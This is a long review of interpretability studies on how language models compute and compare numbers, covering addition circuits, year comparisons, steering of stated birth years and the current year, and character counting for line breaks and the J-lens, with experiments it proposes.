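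This result also bears on whether the model estimates the sum. If it combined an estimate near 578 with a final 2, it should answer 582 rather than 572, because 582 is closer to 578. An answer of 572 makes more sense if the tens digit has its own circuit. However, the two accounts predict different answers only when the last digit changes by more than five, and the researchers averaged over all 200 problems. A simple way to test the accounts against each other would be to separate the problems by the size of the change.

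Models that write one digit at a time must account for a carry before they calculate the digits that cause it. Baeumel and colleagues found that when Gemma 2 9B is about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, it has a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that mostly disappears after a few layers, and no units circuit. They connect this with their earlier finding that models calculate only one digit beyond the one they are about to write.

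Looking one digit ahead is enough to find the first digit of 347 + 231, because 4 + 3 = 7 can't reach 10 even with a carry from the units. It isn't enough for 347 + 252 = 599 or 347 + 254 = 601, where the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units produce a carry.

With two numbers and random digits, this happens in one problem out of ten. With $k$ numbers, the units can carry anything from 0 to $k-1$, so the first digit is uncertain whenever the last digit of the tens total is at least $11-k$. For up to ten numbers, the probability of this is

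$$P(\text{uncertain}) = \frac{k-1}{10}$$

For seven numbers it is 60%, so long sums should be especially hard for models that write digit by digit.

Some comparisons depend on the units too. A model can't reliably judge whether 347 + 252 is above 600 without them.

### Does the model estimate at all?

A third description of addition comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which argues that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some of the possible answers, rather than with a single procedure. On 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, such as whether the result is even. The model gives the correct answer because more of the rules favour it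 than favour any other number.

About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to do each operation well. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic. They counted a match when more than 60% of the problems overlapped, so other descriptions could also fit the same neurons.

Much of the disagreement between these accounts is about description. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark all studied GPT-J, and their results fit together reasonably well. A neuron active only near the peaks of a wave with a period of 10 behaves like a rule about the last digit, and one that follows a wave with a period of 100 behaves like a rule about a range. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics are parts of digit circuits. For example, they found a neuron in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999.

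The studies clearly disagree about which layers do the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues attribute the calculation of remainders mainly to attention layers, while the other studies of language models find that attention mostly copies the numbers to the last token and MLP layers do the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues used a GPT-2-XL model with extra training on addition, which may explain the difference, but nobody has shown this.

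The more important conflict is over whether models have a separate magnitude path at all. Every account includes components that narrow down the size of the answer. On the two-path account those components estimate a quantity, and on the digit account they calculate leading digits. Both kinds of component would favour numbers of roughly the right size, so an experimenter has to look at where their ranges begin and end:

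- A neuron for the hundreds digit should have a range that begins and ends at round hundreds, such as 900 to 999.
- A neuron for the tens digit should respond to the same tens in every hundred, such as 150–159, 250–259 and 350–359.
- A neuron for approximate size should have a single range, which can begin and end anywhere.

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't represent the hundreds digit, and testing it on results between 250 and 280 would show whether it depends on the tens digit alone. The features for a sum near 92 in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like an estimate, but the answer of 98 after the edit is equally consistent with a fixed tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues examined only the 20 highest-scoring neurons per layer for each digit in one model, and they call their interpretation preliminary. Models probably have some components for approximate size, but these studies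 don't establish how much of an ordinary sum depends on them.

### From sums to comparisons

Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates 36 + 59 as part of producing the exact sum, it may not use the same path to answer "Is 36 + 59 more than 60?" It could use just the estimate, finish the sum and compare the result with 60, or use components that play no part in stating sums.

Some evidence suggests that models reuse arithmetic. On the expression (4 + 5) × 3, Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 but also feed into the multiplication that gives 27. A model can therefore use a sum in a later step without outputting it, and that step could be a comparison. The case study *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts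 the result to February, apparently with the same components that it uses for other addition. But both tasks need the exact sum, so they don't show that a model can reuse an estimate.

Researchers have also traced comparisons, but in other models. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the type of feature used for Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace a greater-than task in GPT-2 small. In 2026, Juan and colleagues intervened on exact answers, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reported interventions on comparisons, but again not in the same model.

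The edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a good starting point for a test that includes both. Suppressing the final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, so the experimenter could make the same edit and ask whether the sum is above 96. A second test could suppress the path for approximate size and ask whether the sum is above 60. The possible mechanisms predict different results:

| What the comparison uses | Final 6 suppressed: above 96? | Size path suppressed: above 60? |
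| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished sum | Changes from "no" to "yes" | Agrees with whatever sum the model states |
| The size path | Stays the same | Becomes unreliable |
| Other components | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The limit of 96 matters because it lies between the two stated sums, 95 and 98. The experimenter would also have to ask for the sum after each edit to check that the edit worked.

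## Changing before-or-after judgements by intervention

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, compares years. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined which two digits it would write next. The model has to output a particular year, but the task needs only a coarse judgement, because any number from 33 to 99 counts as correct.

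### A circuit for later years

Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 of these sentences and scored the model by the total probability it gave to later years, minus the total it gave to the rest:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

Here $s$ is the last two digits of the start year, and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit number $y$. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% out of a possible 100%. It gave most of the probability to the 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because wars and dynasties in its training data tended to last about that long.

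To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another without changing its other connections. They took the replacement activations from the same sentences with the start year changed to one ending in 01. Almost every year in a century comes after 01, so a component given these activations promotes years that are too early for the original sentence.

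The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers, numbered 8 to 11. The heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where their output promotes that exact year above every other token. MLP layers 9 and 10 then promote all the later years, and layer 11 promotes roughly the next 50. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 together produce a rough version of the comparison, which no single neuron makes alone. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used a different tracing method and also identified MLP layer 10 and one of the same heads.

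When everything outside the circuit received the sentences ending in 01, the model still scored 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues report as 89.5% of its original performance. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model now preferred years that were too early. They also tested how much of the model's performance the circuit recovered on other prompts, where YY stands for any two digits:

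| Prompt | Performance recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Something started in 17YY and ended in 17… | 98.8% |
| A price ranges from $17YY to $17… | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17… | 67.8% |

Adding another MLP layer and two more heads raised the last figure to 90.3%. The circuit was also active when it shouldn't have been. When a sentence gave 17YY as the year something ended and left the start year to be filled in, the model still predicted a year after 17YY.

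One of the prompts was the list 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, which should continue with exactly 1705. GPT-2 small used entirely different components for prompts like this, but it failed the task, spreading its probability about evenly on both sides of the last year in the list. Those components therefore can't be a working mechanism for exact years.

Inside the circuit, the activations were arranged in order of the start year, which looks like a magnitude code, but the comparison evidently didn't depend much on this order. Removing the directions that carried it made little difference. Even when Hanna and colleagues removed all the information about the year that a linear probe could read from the heads' output, the score only fell to 64.7%.

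### Moving a stated birth year

GPT-2 small's prompt contained the start year, but a model asked when someone was born has to retrieve the year from memory. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions that control such answers. They asked Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta, for people's birth and death years and for the population, elevation, longitude and latitude of places.

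For each property, the researchers recorded the activations at the names of 1,000 well-known people or places, about 30% of the way through the model. They then used partial least squares, a regression method, to find the directions in which activations varied most closely with the value the model stated, whether or not it was correct. Seven directions explained 91% of the variation in stated birth years. When the researchers shuffled the values or used random activations, the method found no predictive directions.

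They added multiples of a single direction to the model's activations for 100 people they had not used in the regression. They edited five neighbouring layers at once to stop later layers from undoing the change. The stated birth year generally rose as the multiple increased, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the order always matched. The correlation was 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

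The edits moved the answer in jumps. Llama 2 13B correctly states that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Edits along one direction changed the year to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012, and edits in the opposite direction changed it to 1882 and 1880. A rank correlation can be as high for such jumps as for smooth movement, so the high scores don't show that an experimenter could use the direction to select a particular year.

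Popper's example is also relevant to the mixed case, in which the model combines a coarse estimate with a separate last digit to give the year. If the edit had changed only the estimate, the stated year should have kept its last digit, as in 1912 or 1922, but only two of the seven new years end in 2. Either the edit also changed the last digit, or the model selected a familiar year close to the new estimate.

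Adding the birth-year direction also raised the stated death year, with a correlation of 0.68. That is reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but edits also affected less closely related properties. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property that Heinzerling and Inui meant to change and 0.53 for the others. They suggest that this model may use a general code for small and large values, which it converts into a year or a population depending on the question.

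### Changing who was born first

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied the same regression method to comparisons. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct which of two people was born or died first, and which of two places had the higher latitude, using only people and places whose dates or latitudes it could state correctly. With the best of ten wordings, it correctly answered about 75% of the birth and death questions but only 56% of the latitude questions.

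The researchers fitted five directions to the activations at each name while the model processed the comparison. These explained over 80% of the variation in each property. They then added the most predictive direction to the last token of the second name and left the first name unchanged. For births and deaths, this changed clearly more answers than adding a random direction did. For latitude the difference was small, perhaps because the model's answers were already close to chance. The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers. Birth-year edits had similar effects in Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

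However, the measure counted every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction. Suppose the question is whether Einstein was born before Popper. Moving Popper's birth year later could turn a "no" into a "yes", but it should never turn a "yes" into a "no". An edit that made the model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the dates would also have scored well. The comparison with a random direction shows that the fitted direction is special, but not that the model's answers followed the edited date. El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the size of the edit, which they didn't explore fully.

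### Does one direction do both?

The two studies look like halves of a single experiment, but they differ in several ways:

| | Heinzerling and Inui | El-Shangiti and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Question used to find the direction | What is the value? | Which value is larger or earlier? |
| Place of the edit | Tokens around the name, in five layers | Last token of the second name, in one layer |
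| Measure | Rank correlation with the stated value | Share of answers that changed |

Both edits worked at the name and in the model's earlier layers. In Mistral 7B, the effect on comparisons peaked around layer 11 of 32, close to the depth that Heinzerling and Inui chose for stated values. This would make sense if a model retrieves a date once and uses it for both answers, as the one-route and separate-readouts hypotheses predict.

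But the directions might be different, since each team fitted its own to a different question. Even a single direction that changed both answers could work by altering something the model computes before either date, such as a rough estimate of when the person lived. A model with two separate representations might compute both from that estimate.

Neither team asked for both answers after the same edit. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare entities, still listed as an open question whether updating a model's numerical knowledge would change its comparisons.

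Models' ordinary answers suggest that knowing when events happened isn't enough to put them in order. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), models dated major events fairly well but were bad at saying which of two happened first, with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 scoring close to 50%. Noise in a date used for both tasks can't explain this, because it would cause errors in the exact year before it caused errors in the order. The comparison itself may have failed, or the models may have misunderstood the question. Wording matters a lot here, since Llama 3 8B's scores on birth comparisons ranged from 50.0% to 75.6% across El-Shangiti and colleagues' ten versions of the question.

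Popper's stated years suggest how to run the missing experiment. After each edit, the experimenter would ask for his birth year and also whether he was born before a given year. Using a fixed year instead of a second person means that the model has only one date to retrieve. If both answers come from the same number, the comparison should change when the stated year passes the limit. In units where 1 is the largest edit, Popper's results predict these changes:

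| Question | Size of edit at which the answer should become "no" |
| --- | --- |
| Was he born before 1915? | Between 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Was he born before 1940? | Between 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Was he born before 1960? | Between 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Was he born before 1990? | Between 0.7 and 0.8 |

If all four answers changed at the same point, the edit would probably be biasing the model towards "no". If the answers changed at different points, each far from its predicted point, the comparison would probably be using a different date from the one the model states.

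A single direction may not be enough for every question about time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on the year in the question. Patching in the activation at the subject from a prompt with a different year changed the answer. Adding the average difference between the two years, measured on other subjects, had only a small part of that effect, so most of what the year changed was specific to the subject. The study concerns years that a question supplies rather than years a model retrieves, but its result is a reason to test any shared direction on people who were not used to find it.

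### Changing a number's size but not its digits

Some studies from 2026 come closer to testing both answers, although none edits a remembered birth year. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The larger of 3 and 10 is 10, but when they patched in activations from a prompt about 60 and 10, the model output 3. It apparently compared the numbers as if the first were 60, but still wrote the first number as it appeared in the original prompt.

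The separate-representations hypothesis predicts this result when an edit changes only rough size. But Hindupur and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the model works out the position of the larger number and uses it to produce the answer. The prompt contains the exact digits, so the model doesn't have to recover them from the representation it uses to compare the numbers. A model can't get Popper's birth year this way because the question doesn't include it.

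Their account of the comparison is unusually complete. By layer 13 of 28, the activation at each number varies with its size along a single direction, although the activations together lie on a curve. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two representations along nearly perpendicular directions. Six neurons in layer 14 compare numbers within limited ranges, and six more in layer 15 combine the results into a single judgement. Freezing those 12 neurons made edits to the sizes much less effective.

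The numbers in each pair always had different first digits and differed by at least 10, so a code for the first digit might have been enough to compare them. Hindupur and colleagues also point out that their edits show what can change the comparison but not what the model needs to make it. Hanna and colleagues had removed similar directions from GPT-2 small with little effect. The two results are compatible if a model has several ways to compare numbers.

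To compare 3 metres with 200 centimetres, a model could first convert both to the same unit, but it doesn't have to. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, edits to a subspace for each converted length worked better than chance, but not as well as the edits to the number and unit differences. Qwen3-4B-Base therefore seems to judge which length is greater largely without using the converted number, which it would need to give an exact answer.

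### Two versions of the current year

The clearest double dissociation involving years concerns which year a model treats as the present. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* For the exact output, they asked models what year it is. For the coarse judgement, they gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense or in the present or future. They took the first year for which the past tense became less likely as the model's present.

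They then edited the weights of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, to move the current year to eight different targets. One kind of edit taught a new completion for "The current year is". The other taught new associations between years and tenses. Each changed one answer and almost completely spared the other, as these six targets illustrate:

| Target year | Stated year edited: states | Stated year edited: tense changes at | Tense edited: states | Tense edited: tense changes at |
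| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 1988 | 2023 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2020 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2022 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2020 | 2022 | 2223 |

The most distant targets are far enough from 2023 that changing a shared value should have clearly moved both answers. This rules out a single route from one stored year to both answers, but it doesn't rule out a shared year with two readouts, because each edit trained the model on only one kind of answer and may have changed only that readout. The tense edit also included 80% of the years between the old present and the new one, so the model could have learned a new tense for each year without changing any representation of "now".

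Evidence from prompts makes it less likely that a model uses the same year to state the date and to choose tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2-1B with the current year in its system prompt, then replaced that year with each of 351 others. The model stated the new year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its tenses changed at the right year only 1.7% of the time. If it chose tenses by comparing each year with the one it would state, the two figures should have been similar.

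In the tense task, a model could choose the tense by learning which verbs usually follow each year, without representing the current year or comparing other years with it. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in the second stage of OLMo2's training data, and the counts alone implied that the present was 2024. OLMo2-1B's choices of tense implied 2023, and OLMo2-7B's implied 2024. In contrast, OLMo2-1B learned to state the year consistently only when its developers trained it to follow instructions. Before that, its answers to ten versions of the question averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years.

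Interventions inside OLMo2-7B also point to different mechanisms. Intervening on a single direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22, was enough to change the tense. When the researchers disabled parts of the model while it stated the current year, the important tokens and layers varied with the wording of the question. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the weight edits, because the researchers found no consistent mechanism for the exact output to compare with the one for tense.

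Other models varied in how often their tenses matched the stated year. When the prompt gave a new year, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B always stated it correctly, but the 9B model changed its tenses to match only 1.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the 27B model. Some models may therefore learn to use the stated year for tense as well, although Gemma3-27B's tenses matched for only 25.6% of the target years.

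### One edit, two answers about sounds

Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, applied one type of edit to both coarse and exact answers. They studied AF-Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, three models that answer questions about recordings. The coarse question was whether one sound came before or after another, and the exact question was when a sound began, in seconds.

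The researchers found the edit using 30-second recordings with a single sound each. They took the activations at the sound's name in the question, subtracted the average for that type of sound, and averaged the results for every 2.5-second interval. The resulting vectors traced a curve from the beginning of the recording to the end. To steer a model, they moved the activation at a sound's name along this curve towards either end.

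Steering strongly affected judgements about order in natural recordings. When the original answer disagreed with the direction of the edit, steering changed it in 82% of cases for AF-Next, 84.2% for MOSS-Audio and 70.7% for Qwen3-Omni. When the original answer already agreed, it stayed the same 99.5% of the time. Unlike El-Shangiti and colleagues' measure, these figures show that the answers moved in the intended direction.

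The same edits didn't consistently move the stated start times. Steering towards the end had little effect on AF-Next or MOSS-Audio. Steering towards the beginning could make both models' late answers much earlier, and often reset AF-Next's late answers to zero. Qwen3-Omni's answers moved a little in both directions. Primus and Widmer conclude that the models use a separate mechanism to locate sounds precisely, and that the coarse code can only bias or override it.

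Lost precision can't explain this result, because Primus and Widmer shifted the position instead of blurring it. A shift changes "before" to "after" only if it moves the sound past the one it is compared with. If the model read the start time from the same position, the start time should have moved too.

The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because the recordings for the order question contained two clearly ordered sounds, while those for the timing question only had to contain the target sound exactly once. An edit of the same strength may have moved the position less in the timing recordings. AF-Next's results also provide little evidence about exact timing, because before any steering it gave 0 or 1.5 seconds as the start time in about 70% of cases. The results for MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni are more informative, with average errors of about 2 seconds.

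The result is also only a single dissociation. To show a double dissociation, an experimenter would have to move the stated start time without changing the judged order. The two sounds would need to be close enough together that the new time fell on the other side of the second sound.

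## Counting characters for a line break and for an explicit answer

In experiments on line length, an edit changes the number a model outputs but not where it ends a line. This is a single dissociation, like the one in Primus and Widmer's study of sounds.

Emails, source code and old printed documents often have line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word wouldn't fit. It has to infer the width from earlier lines and, because its input is tokens instead of characters, work out how much of the current line it has used.

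### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide when to break a line. This is the 2024 model whose addition Lindsey and colleagues studied. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and represents the total as a position on a curve in activation space. Nearby counts have nearby positions, so the curve is a magnitude code. A family of features lies along the curve, each active over a limited range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

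A curve that bends through several dimensions can separate neighbouring character counts without making the activations for large counts very large. On a straight line, 42 and 43 can only be far apart if 0 and 150 are extremely far apart.

The model represents the line width in a similar way, and certain attention heads compare the two. Each head "twists" the count curve so that every count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then responds most strongly when the line has a particular number of characters left. A simplified version puts both quantities on a circle with a period of 80 characters. If $w$ is the width, $c$ is the count and $d$ is the head's preferred distance from the end of the line, the head's response is

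$$\text{response}_d = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(w-c-d)}{80}\right)$$

Two such heads, one preferring a distance of 0 and the other 20, would respond like this:

| Characters left | Head preferring 0 | Head preferring 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 35 | −0.92 | 0.38 |

The first head hardly distinguishes 5 from 6, because its response changes slowly near its peak. The second head distinguishes them better but responds identically to 5 and 35. Together they give a finer estimate than either alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines several heads with different preferred distances in roughly this way.

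The model then has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two estimates along nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph, so a straight line can separate words that fit from words that don't.

The model only has to decide whether to break the line, but the decision can depend on a single character. If five characters are left, a word that needs six won't fit, even though it is only one character too long. Line breaking can therefore require a precise judgement, even though the model makes it by combining coarse signals.

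Other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the work on models including Llama 3.1 8B and reported some disagreement with the original. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well they place line breaks. The details for Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore not apply to every model that can wrap text.

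### Reading and swapping words with the J-lens

A model that breaks lines correctly has some kind of character count, but it might not use that count to answer a question about line length. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), again with Gurnee as first author, tested this with the J-lens, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) finds the words a model is disposed to say by measuring how small changes affect its present and later output. Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change affects the final layer at that position and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes these effects, and the J-lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

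$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context and keeps the activation's general tendency to produce particular words. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

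$W_U$ is the model's fixed output matrix. The result is a ranked list of tokens, computed as if a single matrix had replaced all the layers after $\ell$.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The readouts make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next token.

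The researchers can also exchange one word for another. They put the J-lens vectors for the two words, $v_s$ and $v_t$, into a matrix $V$, use its pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ to measure how much of each vector the activation contains, and swap the two amounts:

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If an activation contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.2 of "French", the edited activation contains 0.2 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French", and the rest stays the same. If the original activation contains almost none of either, the swap changes almost nothing.

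### One passage, three tasks

The researchers used eleven short passages with line breaks and gave the model three tasks: continue the passage, state a line's character count, or give the first letter of that count. They then mapped every number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties, at every token position. One passage gave these results:

| Task | Number tokens in the readout | Before the swap | After the swap |
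| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks at about the right column | Breaks in the same place |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

On the other passages, the model also did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and its answers to the two questions reliably followed the swap, but its line breaks didn't.

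This is a clear single dissociation, but it does not separate a coarse judgement from an exact output. The first-letter question usually needs only a rough count, because every number in the forties and fifties begins with F and every number in the sixties and seventies begins with S. Yet its answer changed along with the exact answer, while the line break, which can need a precise count, stayed the same.

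The tasks differ in how the model uses the count. The researchers describe line breaking as automatic, and say that stating a number or finding its first letter requires explicit report or flexible reasoning. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which kind of processing a given task will use.

The swap should also have changed the stated number from 46 to 66, but the model answered 65, possibly because its activations also partly represented 45, which the same swap would have turned into 65. The swap reliably controlled the approximate number, but this example doesn't show that it could select an exact one.

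### Why the line break stayed in place

The swap might have spared the line break even if the model had used numbers in the J-space to decide. A line break depends on the difference between the width and the count, so adding 20 to both changes nothing. Suppose the width is 46, the count is 42 and the next word needs six characters, including its space:

| Edit | Width | Count | Space left | Start a new line? |
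| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46 | 42 | 4 | Yes |
| Add 20 to both | 66 | 62 | 4 | Yes |
| Add 20 to the width only | 66 | 42 | 24 | No |

Only the last edit is a good test. However, the swap sometimes makes the same edit by accident, because it changes only numbers in the forties. If the count is 38 and the width is 46, a ten-character word doesn't fit. The swap would raise the width to 66 but leave the count at 38, so a model that relied on these numbers would put the word on the same line. Looking separately at the breaks where a long word would take the count from the thirties past the width would therefore show whether the equal shift matters.

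The swap probably left the line break unchanged because it had very little to exchange. In the readouts, number tokens were almost never among the top three while the model was continuing a passage. This supports the view that line breaking doesn't use the J-space, but it also means the unchanged line break adds little evidence beyond the readouts. Checking only the top three tokens could miss a weakly represented number that still influenced the decision.

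A companion experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but unstated, and swapped the language's name for another in the J-space. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whether the model was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it or simply continuing the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named and changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. This is better evidence that a word can be present in the J-space without controlling an automatic task. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage.

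Which layers do the work may also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku does much of its counting in early layers, where the J-lens finds little that is readable. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 also compares the count with the line width in early layers, editing later layers can't affect the comparison, whatever format the numbers are in.

### Whether the three tasks share a count

The researchers think the same information is available in all three tasks, and that the model brings it into the J-space only when a question requires it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) agree in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describing the result as the same information passing from automatic to accessible use on demand. They also cite evidence that visual illusions can change what people report seeing without necessarily changing how they move their hands.

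On this account, the model keeps one count for line breaking and copies it to answer questions. The copy is a separate representation in the causal sense, since the experimenters could edit it without moving the line break. But it would still come from the same source, much as the separate-readouts hypothesis proposes.

The experiment doesn't establish that the copy has this source. The model might count again when it has to answer a question, using different components. Its correct answers on all three tasks show that it had enough information for each, but two independent counts would produce the same answers. An edit to the count that controls line breaking could distinguish the possibilities:

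| Organisation | Edit | Line break | Stated count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One count, copied for questions | Change the J-space copy | Stays | Changes |
| One count, copied for questions | Change the original count | Moves | Changes |
| Two independent counts | Change the J-space count | Stays | Changes |
| Two independent counts | Change the line-breaking count | Moves | Stays |

The researchers made only the edits in the first and third rows, where the predictions are identical. The second and fourth rows require edits to the curved representation. Gurnee and colleagues used interventions to check their account of line breaking, but they did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and did not also ask the model for the count.

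They also found character sequences that disrupt the model's counting, which they call visual illusions. An experimenter could insert one into a passage, then ask the model for the line's length and also let it continue the text. If the illusion moved the line break but not the stated count, it would complete a double dissociation. If it changed both by the same amount, a shared count would be more likely, although the same illusion might disrupt two separate counters.

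### How precise is the count in the J-space?

Another experiment suggests that the count in the J-space is approximate. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout progressed from words such as "lines" and "length" to "forty". But the readout also included 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty".

These neighbours seem to come from a magnitude code, since 39 is close to 40 in size but shares neither of its digits. However, a precise count of 40 could also produce them if the J-lens vectors for similar numbers point in similar directions. The readout often includes related words that the model hasn't read. For example, after the model had read only "shark" in a list, the readout showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine".

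The error rates are stronger evidence against treating the number in the readout as an exact count that the model copies into its answer. In Claude Opus 4.5, the highest-ranked number matched the true line width only 14% to 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction. The wording may have affected whether the model understood the task, so these figures don't measure only its precision.

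### Small numbers that don't swap

The experiment that replaced France with China also tested how well the J-lens handles number words. It covered four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four kinds of question about each category.

The swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. They sometimes succeeded for months and rarely for animals. Over all 192 trials, 40% of the swaps succeeded, and this rose to 53% when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

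The swap's success depended on how strongly the original item was present in the J-space. Countries were the most strongly present and number words the least. As in line breaking, the swap can't change much if there is little to exchange. This fits both of the researchers' explanations, that the model computes with small integers outside the J-space or that it represents them along directions the J-lens vectors don't match. In the second case, numbers could be part of the shared workspace that the J-space is meant to approximate, and the J-lens would miss them.

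The empty readout in the line-break task could likewise mean either that the model keeps the count out of its workspace or that it holds the count in a format the J-lens can't read. The J-lens can detect counts of this size when the model answers the two questions about line length, which favours the first explanation. But the model could also convert the count into a more readable format only when it has to give an answer.

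### Arithmetic, step by step

The J-lens works much better on numbers that a model calculates on the way to an answer. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It answered 49, and the readouts showed the intermediate results in the right order. The number 21 reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 in the final layers.

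The researchers then changed each number by adding the difference between the average activations for two values. Changing 21 affected the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, and changing 42 only at around 79%. These are the same depths at which the numbers became readable.

Swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed that later steps used these numbers:

| Swap | Answer that became much more likely | Calculation it matches |
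| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 → 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 → 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The first two swaps insert the same number, 63, but lead to different answers. If the swap had only made the model more likely to say "63" or a number near it, the answer shouldn't have depended on which number was replaced. The model can therefore use an exact number in the J-space for further arithmetic. This evidence is much clearer than that from the line-length experiment, because each swap should produce one particular answer.

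The inputs to the calculation behaved differently. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests the model does the first addition outside the J-space and makes only the result, 21, available there. The number 2 never appeared by itself, and the model seems to combine it with the multiplication sign into "doubled". Swapping the final 7 made the expected new answer more likely, but 49 remained the top prediction.

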